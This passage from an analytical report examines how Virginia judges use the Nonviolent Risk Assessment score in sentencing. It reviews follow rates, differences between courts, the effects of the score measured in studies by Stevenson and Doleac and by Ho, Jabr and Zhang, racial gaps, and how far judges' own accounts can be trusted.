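Judges gave alternatives to 42.2 percent of low-risk defendants and 23.4 percent of higher-risk ones, a gap of 18.8 percentage points. With so many cases, chance would account for only about 2 points either way, so judges were clearly more likely to give alternatives to defendants the form rated low-risk.

Judges don't rely heavily on the form's recommendations. Their sentences matched the recommendations in 61 percent of scored cases, counting an ordinary sentence for a higher-risk defendant as a match. Assigning the same number of alternative sentences at random would have produced a match in about 52 percent of cases, and assigning none would have produced a match in 54 percent.

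The follow rate doesn't measure how many of these sentences the score changed, because some low-risk defendants would have received an alternative anyway. Judges often choose an alternative without a recommendation, as they did for 941 defendants in the higher-risk group. If judges without the NVRA had given low-risk defendants alternatives at the same rate as higher-risk ones, about 795 of the 3,396 low-risk defendants would have received one. The score could then explain the other 638 alternatives that low-risk defendants received.

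But judges would probably have treated the two groups differently even without the score, because most of what the form counts is also in the case file. The score did not cause any part of the gap that comes from the judge's own reading of the file, so 638 is closer to an upper limit on the score's effect than to an estimate of it.

Even the ceiling depends on the assumption that, without the form, low-risk defendants would have received alternatives at least as often as higher-risk ones. Jail counts as an alternative only when the guidelines recommended prison. If the guidelines recommended jail more often for low-risk defendants, who tend to have shorter criminal records, judges had fewer ways to give them an alternative.

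Judges gave an alternative to 32 percent of the people with scores, more than the lowest-risk 25 percent the legislature wanted to divert. But 941 of those alternatives, or 40 percent, went to people whom the form had rated higher-risk. If judges had given the same number of alternatives but only to low-risk defendants, the follow rate would have been 70 percent.

Judges used the alternatives they had for a different group of people from the one the legislature described. Their choices may still have been right, because a higher-risk defendant with an addiction may gain more from treatment than a low-risk defendant who doesn't need it, and the NVRA does not measure need.

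### From 7 percent to 85 percent

The rate of alternative sentences varies greatly within the state. Virginia groups its 120 Circuit Courts into 31 judicial circuits, and the table shows the lowest and highest rates among the circuits and among individual judges.

| Defendants | Range between circuits | Range between judges |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible | 19 to 54 percent | 11 to 65 percent |
| Low risk | 22 to 67 percent | 7 to 85 percent |
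| Higher risk | 11 to 51 percent | 0 to 60 percent |

One judge followed the low-risk recommendation in 7 percent of cases and another in 85 percent. Part of that difference is luck, because judges with few cases tend to have the most extreme rates. If none of it were luck, Dana's chance of an alternative sentence could be twelve times as high in one courtroom as in the other.

*Assessing Risk* reports the range of follow rates among 99 judges, with an average of 41 percent. These judges had at most about 34 low-risk defendants each on average. If every judge had exactly 34 and the same 42 percent inclination to grant an alternative, chance alone would typically produce a lowest rate of about 21 percent and a highest of about 63 percent. The actual range is wider, but judges' caseloads also differ. A judge with only 10 low-risk defendants could easily grant between one and seven alternatives,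 or 10 to 70 percent, without being unusual.

Circuits have more cases, so chance affects their rates less. They averaged about 110 low-risk defendants each. If all 31 circuits had that many and were equally inclined to follow the recommendation, their rates would typically range from about 32 to 52 percent. The actual range was 22 to 67 percent. Some circuits are much smaller than average, which would widen the expected range, but chance probably doesn't explain all the differences between circuits.

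Judges can also see different kinds of cases. One may see mostly people caught with a small amount of cocaine, while another sees people who repeatedly steal from the same stores. The guidelines may recommend a few months in jail for one low-risk defendant and several years in prison for another. Plea agreements also differ from place to place. *Judging Risk* acknowledges that courts may have different defendants and resources, and takes no position on how consistent courts should be.

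The type of offense alone probably doesn't explain follow rates as far apart as 7 and 85 percent. If every judge in Virginia granted alternatives to 50 percent of low-risk drug offenders and 30 percent of low-risk thieves, a judge with only drug cases would have a follow rate of 50 percent, a judge with only thefts would have 30 percent, and everyone else would fall between them. For the mix of cases alone to produce rates of 7 and 85 percent, judges everywhere would have to refuse an alternative almost always in some kinds of low-risk case and grant one almost always in others. A binding plea agreement might create cases like that.

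The published ranges mix differences between judges with differences between circuits. Comparing judges within one courthouse would be more informative. If clerks assign cases by rotation, those judges should receive similar defendants over a year, so a lasting difference in how often they follow the recommendation would come from the judges.

A judge with a high follow rate may also not be paying attention to the score. Suppose one judge grants alternatives to 70 percent of low-risk defendants and 60 percent of higher-risk ones, while a colleague grants them to 40 percent and 10 percent. The first judge follows more low-risk recommendations, but the gap between the two groups is only 10 points, compared with 30 for the colleague. Rates for higher-risk defendants vary so much between judges that some judges with the highest follow rates may simply be lenient with everyone. To check this,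 researchers would have to publish each judge's gap as well as the follow rate.

### Does treatment explain the differences?

Many judges surveyed by Monahan and colleagues blamed a lack of local programs. Garrett, Jakubow and Monahan (2019) tested this explanation, which they call the treatment resource hypothesis, in *Judicial Reliance on Risk Assessment in Sentencing Drug and Property Offenders*. If it is right, low-risk defendants should receive alternatives more often in circuits where more treatment is available.

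*Assessing Risk* compares the sentences of low-risk defendants in Virginia with measures of public mental health and substance abuse services in each judicial circuit. It looks only at alternative sentences that did not involve jail. The services are overseen by 40 local bodies called Community Service Boards. For each circuit, the researchers calculated the share of the population that received the services, the services' capacity, and their cost per head. These measures rose and fell together, so the choice between them probably made little difference.

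The likelihood of a no-jail alternative rose from 44 percent in the jurisdictions with the fewest resources to 71 percent in those with the most, a large association. These figures are almost certainly shares of the low-risk defendants who received an alternative, because judges gave only 42 percent of all low-risk defendants an alternative of any kind, including jail. Statewide, 53 percent of those who received an alternative got one without jail, which fits between 44 and 71.

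On that reading, the availability of treatment is associated with the kind of alternative a judge chooses. Of every 100 low-risk defendants who received an alternative, 44 avoided jail where services were scarcest and 71 where they were most plentiful. Alternatives with and without jail both count as following the recommendation, so this difference would not show up in the follow rate. The difference is much weaker evidence about why that rate is 22 percent in one circuit and 67 percent in another, although Garrett, Jakubow and Monahan present their result as one explanation for how often judges offer alternatives at all.

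It is also uncertain whether the availability of treatment affects sentences or sentences affect the measure of availability. The number of people in treatment depends partly on judges, because each treatment order adds a patient to the local count. Capacity is a better measure of supply, but a county that pays for more treatment may also elect prosecutors who favor it, or have fewer people facing long sentences. These influences are hard to separate with only 31 circuits. A stronger study would follow the same circuits over time and check whether sentences changed after a new program opened.

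The availability of local treatment can't easily explain differences between judges in the same circuit, because they can send defendants to the same programs. Four in five of the low-risk defendants who received an alternative had no substance abuse treatment listed in their sentence, although probation officers may have arranged some later. Judges also gave alternatives to 941 higher-risk defendants in the same year. Some of those defendants may have been in circuits with plenty of programs while low-risk defendants elsewhere went without, but a general shortage does not explain the pattern.

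The complaint still deserves to be taken seriously, because the difference between jail and treatment matters to a defendant as much as anything the follow rate measures. The judges' own account fits the evidence on that difference, but it is a weaker explanation for why 1,963 defendants received no alternative.

### What has changed since 2016

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports that judges followed the recommendation 49.3 percent of the time in fiscal year 2025, up 7 percentage points from 2016. The last row of the table combines the two rows above it.

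| | Fiscal year 2016 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible offenders with a score | 7,416 | 4,225 |
| Share with a low-risk recommendation | 46 percent | 49 percent |
| Follow rate | 42.2 percent | 49.3 percent |
| Alternatives that replaced prison with jail | 47 percent | 33 percent |
| Low-risk defendants given an alternative without that exchange | 22 percent | 33 percent |

The rise is too large to be chance, and the use of jail changed even more. If the two years are comparable, the share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative without a switch from prison to jail grew by half. The rate at which the form recommends an alternative changed little in the meantime. It has been roughly half of the people scored since 2005, according to state data cited in *Judging Risk*.

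Judges nevertheless followed fewer low-risk recommendations in fiscal year 2025 (about 1,020) than in 2016 (1,433), because far fewer people had a score. The people for whom judges followed a low-risk recommendation made up 24 percent of everyone assessed, up from 19 percent in 2016. The 2025 share is almost exactly what the legislature wanted to divert in 1994.

Some of the apparent change may come from record keeping. The 2025 figures leave out 4,267 cases of all kinds in which the court deferred its findings, many of them under a law for first-time drug offenders. The 2016 figures seem to include some similar cases, since 59 of the 1,433 alternatives appear under the heading "first offender". Removing those 59 would lower the 2016 follow rate to 41.2 percent, so leaving out deferred cases probably doesn't explain the rise. The lists of sanctions also changed. Supervised probation fell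 from 86 percent of alternatives to 51 percent, and the most common entry in 2025, "good behavior", does not appear in the 2016 list.

Since July 2021, the guidelines have also let judges use a lower minimum if they find that the defendant accepted responsibility, expressed remorse or gave substantial help to the authorities. If the recommended range starts at three years or less, the minimum drops to zero. Judges used this option in 17.8 percent of all guidelines cases in fiscal year 2025. It lets them give a very light sentence without relying on the NVRA, which makes alternative sentences harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

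Two years of data can't show whether the rate rose gradually or jumped after a change like this one. They also can't show whether judges began taking the score more seriously or became more lenient in general. If the rate of alternative sentences for higher-risk defendants had also risen by 7 points, the gap between the groups would still be 18.8 points, and the higher follow rate wouldn't show that judges were paying more attention to the form. The Commission's 2025 report doesn't give that rate, so the gap can't be calculated for that year.

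## Whether the score changes sentences

Researchers have tried to measure how many of Virginia's alternative sentences the NVRA caused, which the follow rate can't show, by looking for comparable defendants whose judges received no recommendation. They have looked among people who came to court before the NVRA existed and people who scored slightly too high for a recommendation.

### Finding comparable defendants

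A simple comparison of sentences before and after July 2002 would credit the NVRA with everything else that changed in those years, such as new prosecutors or fuller jails. Economists deal with this by subtracting the change among defendants the instrument did not cover, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

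If the share of eligible defendants who go to jail or prison falls from 80 to 76 percent, while the share of ineligible defendants who do falls from 70 to 69 percent, the estimated effect is −4 − (−1) = −3 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the NVRA. It would be wrong if judges had become more lenient with drug offenders in 2002 for some other reason.

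The cut-off offers a different comparison. With the invented cut-off of 20 from Dana's case, someone with 19 points gets the recommendation and someone with 20 does not, although they are almost equally likely to reoffend. If sentences jump between 19 and 20, the recommendation is the likely cause. In this method, called regression discontinuity, researchers fit a line to the sentences on each side of the cut-off:

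sentence = a + b₁(score) + b₂(above) + b₃(score × above) + other facts about the case

The score is measured in points from the cut-off, "above" is 1 for people who miss the recommendation and 0 for the rest, and b₂ is the size of the jump. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. That assumption would fail if a prosecutor took a point off a favored defendant's total to get them the recommendation.

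A jump at the cut-off is an imperfect measure of the score's influence. It compares defendants with a ticked box to defendants with an empty one, and judges may treat an empty box as a warning, so part of the jump could be extra severity above the cut-off. It also describes only people near the cut-off, and Dana, with 9 points, is far below it. The before-and-after comparison covers everyone eligible and measures sentences against those given before there was a score.

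### What the Virginia records show

Stevenson and Doleac applied both methods to Virginia's sentencing records in a study first circulated in 2019 and published in revised form in 2024. The Sentencing Commission supplied data on sentences, guidelines recommendations and risk scores. The data did not include race or gender, so the researchers matched the cases to online court records. They were able to match 96 percent of cases outside two counties. They left out the circuits that had piloted an earlier form.

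The main before-and-after sample in the 2023 Stevenson and Doleac appendix has 64,675 felony cases from the two years on either side of July 2002, including 24,040 that were eligible for the NVRA. The share of eligible defendants under 23 fell by 1.6 percentage points after the NVRA was introduced, which could have distorted a simple before-and-after comparison. But the share fell by about the same amount among ineligible defendants, so subtracting their change in sentences from that of eligible defendants removes the distortion.

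The cut-off comparison covered 9,404 people with scores in the first two years. Scores did not cluster just below the cut-off, although they were too unevenly distributed for a decisive test. Age, race, gender, earlier convictions and the guidelines recommendation did not jump at the cut-off either, so there was no sign that preparers had been adjusting totals.

In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and received sentences about 23 percent longer. In the later appendix, the difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, and the average sentence is 10.7 months. Chance could shift that difference by about 1.6 months either way, so the recommendation probably affects sentences, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

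The score also affected people far from the cut-off. Nobody had scored defendants before 2002, so the researchers predicted each person's score from age, offense, record and, for most defendants, gender. After adoption, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest. Judges already punished higher-risk people more, partly because such people tend to have longer records, but the appendix estimates imply that the link between risk and punishment became between a quarter and a third stronger after adoption.

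Part of the effect may have come through plea bargaining. Stevenson and Doleac write "judges" for brevity but acknowledge that prosecutors have a large role. A judge who said in the survey that she never considers the NVRA could still have approved sentences that it had influenced.

### Why incarceration did not fall

Although the form can only recommend lighter sentences, Stevenson and Doleac found no overall drop in incarceration. The table gives their later estimates. A plus sign means an increase after the form's adoption, relative to ineligible defendants. The 95 percent margins were calculated from the published standard errors.

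| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent to jail or prison | +1.0 point | 1.7 points |
| Sentence length | +4 percent | about 4.5 percent |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 point | 1.1 points |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 points | 1.1 points |

The recommendation made sentences lighter for some people, so a net effect near zero implies that sentences became heavier for others. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded both when the recommendation box was ticked and when it was left empty. Some defendants with high scores therefore seem to have served longer than they would have without the instrument.

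This weakens the defense of the NVRA under limiting retributivism. If the score only spared people punishment, a defendant with a high score could not complain that it had made his sentence harsher. The sentencing records suggest that the score did make some defendants' sentences harsher, although those sentences may still have been within the range they deserved.

The researchers also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. In one simulation, every low-risk person whom the guidelines would have sent to jail went free, and every one facing prison served twelve months in jail instead. Incarceration fell by 7 points. In another, no low-risk person was confined, and incarceration fell by 19 points. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a legal article that discusses the published study, lists a small increase in recidivism among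 the costs of strict adherence and also mentions relatively longer sentences for young defendants.

### Reoffending did not fall either

An instrument that moved jail time from lower-risk people to higher-risk ones could reduce crime without changing the number of people incarcerated. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of this. In 2019 they estimated a statistically significant rise of about one point in new felony convictions within three years of sentencing. Their later estimate for the same measure is slightly smaller and could easily be due to chance, but the rise counted from release is less likely to be. They found no clear change in new charges.

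Estimates of the NVRA's effect on crime vary with the measure and years the researchers choose, and most are close to zero, so they don't show that the NVRA caused crime. But they make a large benefit unlikely. If the method's assumption holds, the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of even half a percentage point in reconviction within three years of sentencing.

One reason may be that the change in sentences was small. The average sentence was under eleven months, so a shift of 7 to 10 percent comes to about a month. Someone kept in jail for one extra month out of 36 still has plenty of time to commit a new offense.

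The score also predicts individual reoffending poorly. Stevenson and Doleac measured its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The form Virginia used until 2013 had an AUC of 0.579. A machine-learning model that used many more facts, including race, reached only 0.591, so the simple worksheet was close to the best anyone could do with those records. Prediction is difficult partly because the NVRA covers people with fairly similar offenses, which leaves few easy comparisons.

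### Did judges lose interest?

In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges appeared to use the score less over time, and inferred that judges had not found it useful. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* also describes Virginia judges changing their practice at first and later relying on the tool less. The abstract of Stevenson and Doleac's published article does not mention a decline.

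The records are not enough to support the inference about usefulness. Judges may have decided that the score added nothing to what they already knew, but prosecutors may also have settled more cases without filling in the form, or new judges may have arrived after the initial publicity had faded. A judge who has learned what kind of person scores below the cut-off might also stop looking at the form but still consider its factors when sentencing.

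One result in the appendix is evidence against a rapid decline. The NVRA's effect on the incarceration of young defendants was about 4 points when the researchers used one year on either side of adoption, and about 5 points when they used four years. If judges had soon abandoned the score, adding the later years should have shrunk the estimate. But the difference is well within the margin of error, so a modest decline is still possible.

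Any early decline may also have reversed, since the follow rate rose between fiscal years 2016 and 2025. An estimate from the first years of the NVRA is therefore a poor measure of how much judges use it today.

### Leniency to young defendants

Age accounts for much of what the NVRA predicts. Under the form in use from 2002 to 2013, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations added only 9. Young people therefore often did not receive the low-risk recommendation. Among defendants for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence, older defendants were 15 percentage points more likely to receive the low-risk recommendation than those under 23.

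Judges offset some of the score's effect on young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score, guidelines recommendation and judge, and found that those under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants did. Adopting the NVRA still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentences by about 12 percent, relative to older defendants. In the 2019 simulation of full compliance, the increases were 15 points and 53 percent. In later simulations, the increase in incarceration ranges from 8 to 16 points, depending on what sentence the researchers assume would replace prison.

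Judges were lenient with young defendants, the group most likely to reoffend, even though the state had given judges a form that counted age heavily. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for lighter punishment, because young people are more impulsive and less mature, and so less to blame. A 20-year-old's age can therefore put him above the cut-off and also make him less culpable. The leniency would look like a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent the next crime, but courts also consider blame.

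*Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, traces this conflict through the history of how courts have punished young people. It starts from an article by Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who call youth a "double-edged sword". Under limiting retributivism, a judge who understands the forecast perfectly could still give a young man a lighter sentence. The judge could reasonably decide that he deserves less than the guidelines recommend and that a high risk of reoffending cannot justify punishing him more than he deserves.

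Some evidence suggests that the leniency is deliberate. If judges had been lenient because they underestimated how often young people reoffend, seeing the score should have corrected the error, yet most of the leniency remained. The gap also barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same score on their own, more detailed risk model, so the young defendants were not safer in any way that the court records captured.

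But the records don't include the judges' reasons. Some judges may have disbelieved the score's prediction, while others may have been concerned about the effects of punishment, such as prison ruining a young person's chances of finding work. Even a carefully considered decision to be lenient because an offender is immature can lead to harm to victims, since the offender may commit another crime.

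A judge can make this choice only if she knows that the score depends heavily on age. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), which summarizes Stevenson and Slobogin's argument for a general audience, gives the hypothetical example of sentencing a young woman whom an unexplained tool has labeled "high risk". A judge may take the label as a finding about the woman's character and not realize that much of it reflects her age. A Virginia judge who looks only at the cover page won't see the points for age.

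Because of this leniency, more accurate tools may also reduce crime less than predicted. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm that made bail decisions reduced crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. Such estimates treat a judge's release of a high-risk person as an error, but a judge who released him because he was 19 would not have decided differently with a better forecast.

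### Black and white defendants with the same score

The same comparison found that Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same risk score, guidelines recommendation and judge. This difference is much harder to defend, because race does not make someone more to blame under any accepted theory of punishment.

Stevenson and Doleac did not find that the NVRA caused this gap. Statewide, the difference between Black and white defendants did not change detectably after adoption, although their 2019 data are consistent with an increase of up to about 12 percent in relative sentence length. Racial gaps grew in the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk recommendation. Black defendants there scored higher on average, and judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

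The form itself also contributed. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guidelines recommendation. The form did not include race, but it included earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status, which explained the largest parts of the difference. Virginia removed employment and marital status from the form in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed incarceration, racial gaps or reoffending.

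### A second study of Virginia

Ho, Jabr and Zhang studied over 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offenses, larceny and fraud, and reached a more favorable conclusion. According to Tulane University, where Ho teaches, the low-risk recommendation increased the likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent for drug offenses, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. It also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

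The university's January 2024 announcement doesn't make clear whether these increases are in percent or percentage points. If 40 of every 100 low-risk drug offenders would have avoided incarceration anyway, an increase of 16 percentage points would bring the number to 56, but an increase of 16 percent would bring it to about 46. The larger effect for drug offenses is plausible either way, because a judge who wants to keep a drug offender out of jail can order treatment, while a county may have no program for thieves.

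Ho, Jabr and Zhang also found that judges more often declined to give low-risk defendants an alternative when the defendants were Black. Black offenders were 6 percent less likely than similar white offenders to get probation, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. The researchers also report that the recommendations led judges to treat men and women more equally. Stevenson and Doleac found that women still received sentences about 12 percent shorter than men with the same score. Both findings can be true if the score reduced an older difference without removing it.

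| Question | Stevenson and Doleac | Ho, Jabr and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommendation make sentences lighter for low-risk people? | Yes, near the cut-off and for the lowest predicted scores | Yes, most of all for drug offenses |
| Did incarceration fall overall? | No detectable fall | Yes, according to Ho |
| Did reoffending fall? | No robust fall | Yes, according to Ho |
| Do Black defendants fare worse at the same risk? | Yes, but with no detectable statewide change after adoption | Yes, judges more often decline alternatives for them |

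The findings on incarceration may conflict less than they seem to. The figures for avoiding incarceration describe people who received a low-risk recommendation, and fewer of them could have been incarcerated even if the number of higher-risk people incarcerated rose by as much. Measuring whether the instrument reduced incarceration overall requires counting both groups. Stevenson and Doleac counted both, so their answer to that question is more convincing.

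The studies agree that there is a racial gap, but they may not agree on its cause. Ho suggests that judges misapply the advice and recommends that they pause before departing from it. But if judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before 2002, the gap in who benefits from the form may be a continuation of that older disparity.

### Does following the advice prevent crime?

Ho told the university, "Overall, it appears clear that following AI recommendations reduces both incarceration and recidivism." Ho based the claim about recidivism on a comparison between two groups of people with low-risk recommendations. About 14 percent of those who received an alternative to incarceration reoffended, compared with 25.71 percent of those whom the judge incarcerated.

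Judges chose who received an alternative to incarceration, so the two groups differ in more than their sentences. Suppose half of 200 low-risk defendants have a steady home and job and a 10 percent chance of reoffending. The other half have neither, and their chance is 30 percent. Judges give an alternative to 80 of the defendants with a steady home and job and 20 of the others, and incarcerate the rest. Of the 100 who receive an alternative, 14 reoffend (8 + 6), compared with 26 of the 100 who are incarcerated (2 + 24). That is almost exactly the gap Ho reports, though in this example the sentence had no effect on whether anyone reoffended.

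If real judges chose like this, the figures would support the opposite of Ho's conclusion. The judges would have spotted the riskier people among those rated safe on the form, and their overrides would have been well informed.

Judges probably don't sort people by risk as well as the example implies. They would have to do far better than the NVRA, and Stevenson and Doleac's model barely improved on the NVRA despite using many more facts. The mix of offenses probably explains part of the gap. In the Sentencing Commission's 2012 test, the reconviction rate was 7 points higher for low-risk property offenders than for low-risk drug offenders. Even if every alternative sentence had gone to a drug offender and every jail term to a property offender, the mix would explain only 7 of the nearly 12 points.

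The remaining possibility is that jail itself made people more likely to reoffend, for example by costing them a job. Other evidence from Virginia gives little support to this. Stevenson and Doleac compared similar people on either side of the cut-off, where the likelihood of incarceration jumps, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2024), which also studied felony defendants in Virginia, found that incarceration reduced reoffending in the short run compared with a conviction without incarceration, as one would expect while people are locked up.

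Both results depend on assumptions. The cut-off method describes only people whose sentence the recommendation changed, and Humphries and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a strong restriction on how judges decide. But the results point in the same direction, and neither method compares people simply by the sentence a judge chose. The 11.7-point gap is therefore weak evidence that following the advice prevents crime. It does show that people given alternatives had a fairly low rate of reoffending, so judges could follow the advice in those cases without a high rate of new crime.

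### Information or cover

Judges received the NVRA score and a recommendation on the same day, so the Virginia records can't show which of the two they responded to. A judge might learn from a low score that a defendant is less dangerous than he seems, or she might already think so and welcome an official document to cite if he commits another crime.

Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders suggests that a score can affect sentences by making leniency easier to defend. The instrument can only raise the top of the recommended range, yet Stevenson and Doleac's *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* found that sentences for rape fell after the state adopted it, while those for sexual assault rose sharply. Their 2019 paper estimated the fall for rape at about 24 percent. The form gives no probability of reoffending, so judges could hardly have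 learned from it that these defendants were less dangerous than they had believed. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made a lenient sentence easier to defend, much as some bail judges told Esthappan.

Stevenson and Doleac named this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a man whose crimes while on release from prison featured in political advertisements in the 1980s. They reached this explanation after seeing a surprising result, and it doesn't explain why sentences for sexual assault moved in the opposite direction. A technical change in how the guidelines used the score for sexual assault, but not for rape, may be part of the reason.

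Bail records from Kentucky allow a cleaner test. Officers there already calculated risk scores before June 2011, when a new law recommended lenient bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The economist Alex Albright could therefore study the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the score. Judges now had official support for leniency toward defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, but not toward nearly identical defendants just above it. Albright concludes that algorithms can change decisions by shifting decision-makers' incentives, as well as by giving them new predictions.

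The recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges varied in how closely they followed them, even when a recommendation would have given the judge cover for leniency. Both Virginia studies found a similar pattern.

### When judges have to give a reason

Kentucky's bail records also show that release rates rose after the state began requiring judges to give reasons for imposing cash bail on low- or moderate-risk defendants, then fell back as judges returned to their earlier habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) discuss Kentucky alongside Virginia in a policy brief on how judges use risk tools.

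Other factors probably affected release rates too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes figures, almost certainly Kentucky's, in which the release rate outside rural areas fell from about 70 percent in January 2010 to 55 percent in January 2016. The 2016 rate was lower than the rate before the reform, so judges cannot simply have returned to their old practice. They may have been seeing more serious cases, or have become stricter for reasons unrelated to the score. Without the rule, the rate might have fallen further.

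A study that ended soon after the reform would have missed the reversal. If Virginia adopted its own rule requiring written reasons, it would therefore need several years of records to judge the rule's effect.

### Comparing judges instead of defendants

The problem with Ho's recidivism figures was that judges decided who went into each group. If judges receive similar cases, a researcher can avoid this by comparing everyone who came before one judge with everyone who came before another, so that the judges' choices about whom to jail don't bias the comparison.

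*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a study by the research organization RAND, made this kind of comparison for bail. Judges who followed the tool's recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate, but the recidivism rates of the defendants assigned to the two groups did not differ. Judges who departed from the recommendations often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

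RAND did not find that fewer of the stricter judges' defendants reoffended, even though more of those defendants were in jail. Fewer should have reoffended if these judges had been good at picking out dangerous people, so the result suggests that many of the overrides kept people locked up without making anyone safer. But judges who often follow a tool may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. RAND found that a judge's age, earlier occupation and area all helped predict how often they followed the recommendations, and half of the variation remained unexplained.

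A similar comparison of Virginia's sentencing judges would give better evidence of whether following the NVRA prevents crime than the 14 and 25.71 percent figures do. Researchers would need to compare judges in the same courthouse and count every eligible defendant.

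## How far to trust what judges report

Virginia's judges say they consult the NVRA in about two thirds of cases, but they follow fewer than half of its low-risk recommendations. These figures aren't evidence that judges exaggerate how much they use it, because a judge can consult the NVRA and then not follow its recommendation. The sentencing records could look the same whether or not the judges answered truthfully.

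### The claims beside the records

The judges answered in words such as "usually", so a comparison with the records has to turn those words into numbers. Suppose "always or almost always" means 90 to 100 percent of cases, "usually" 50 to 90 percent, "sometimes" 10 to 50 percent and "rarely" up to 10 percent. Taking the midpoint of each range, and assuming that every judge has the same number of cases, the average is

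(39 × 95 + 24 × 70 + 8 × 30 + 8 × 5 + 5 × 0) / 84 ≈ 67 percent

Other reasonable boundaries change the result only a little. Five equal ranges would give 70 percent, and four equal ranges with "never" at zero would give 63 percent.

In fiscal year 2016, judges gave alternatives to 42.2 percent of low-risk defendants and 23.4 percent of higher-risk ones, a gap of 18.8 points. The table shows three hypothetical situations, each of which would produce those rates. In the last two, judges who don't look at the score give an alternative to 30 percent of each group.

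| Situation | How often judges look | Low-risk defendants given an alternative | Higher-risk defendants given an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges look as often as they claim, but the score changes nothing | 67 percent of cases | 42.2 percent, whether or not the judge looks | 23.4 percent, whether or not the judge looks |
| Judges look as often as they claim, and the score creates the whole gap | 67 percent of cases | 48.2 percent if the judge looks, 30 if not | 20.1 percent if the judge looks, 30 if not |
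| Judges look less often than they claim, and the score creates the whole gap | 40 percent of cases | 60.5 percent if the judge looks, 30 if not | 13.5 percent if the judge looks, 30 if not |

In the middle row, for example, the overall low-risk rate is 0.67 × 48.2 + 0.33 × 30 = 42.2 percent. All three rows produce the same sentences, although the judges in the top two rows told the truth and those in the bottom row overstated their consulting by 27 points. Judges who never looked at the scores could also produce the 18.8-point gap from the facts in the case file. We therefore can't use the records to check the 67 percent figure.

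The size of any mismatch between what judges report and what the records show also depends on what researchers count as following a risk score. Virginia's follow rate for 2016 falls by about half if a jail term in place of prison doesn't count. Medicine has the same problem. *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy* cites an earlier review of 43 reports in which adherence ranged from 1 to 100 percent, partly because researchers had no standard way to measure it.

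### Why claims and sentences might differ

A judge can read the risk score in every case and still send low-risk defendants to prison. If that explains the Virginia figures, the judges' reports don't contradict the sentencing records. To check, researchers would need to measure how often judges look at the score, which the records don't show, and compare that with what the judges say.

Judges may also overstate a habit that the court system approves of. The chief justice's cover letter and the judges' legal duty to review the guidelines forms may both have encouraged this. Anonymity spared them embarrassment in front of others, but they could still exaggerate in order to think well of themselves. If they overstated how often they consult the risk scores, a measure of how often they look at them would be lower than what they reported. The gap would probably be wider if judges had to sign their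 answers or if the chief justice's letter praised the instrument.

Honest judges can also misremember how often they consult a risk score. Few people keep count, so a judge asked about the past year probably thinks of a few recent or unusual cases and generalizes from them. These errors should make some answers too high and others too low, and they should be smaller if someone asks on the day of the sentencing. A consistent error in one direction would be harder to explain by memory alone.

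Other judges may read and accept the score but depart from it because of a plea agreement, for example, or the lack of a treatment place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge can see things a tool can't. Some of these are informative, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, while others are mostly noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. A judge may sincerely give either kind as a reason for departing from the score.

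The pattern of refusals would help test the reasons judges give. If a shortage of treatment places is the obstacle, refusals should fall mainly on low-risk defendants who need treatment. If judges refuse alternatives just as often to defendants with no addiction, the shortage is probably not the main cause.

The score could also influence sentences without judges noticing. A judge who glances at the ticked box before reading Dana's file may read the rest of it more charitably, then honestly report that she relied on experience. She may also approve a plea agreement without knowing that the score shaped it. Either way, her answer would understate the score's influence. Researchers would have to vary what judges or lawyers see and check whether sentences change to detect that influence.

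One judge could fit several of these descriptions. She might overstate how often she looks at risk scores, ignore a score for a good reason in one case, and not notice a score's effect on her in the next.

### What San Diego's judges weighed

Psychologists test self-insight by comparing what people say matters to them with what predicts their decisions. They collect many decisions, record the facts of each case, and use regression to estimate the weight of each fact, much as designers of risk scores do. If a judge says the criminal record matters most to her but its estimated weight is close to zero, she may be mistaken about how she decides.

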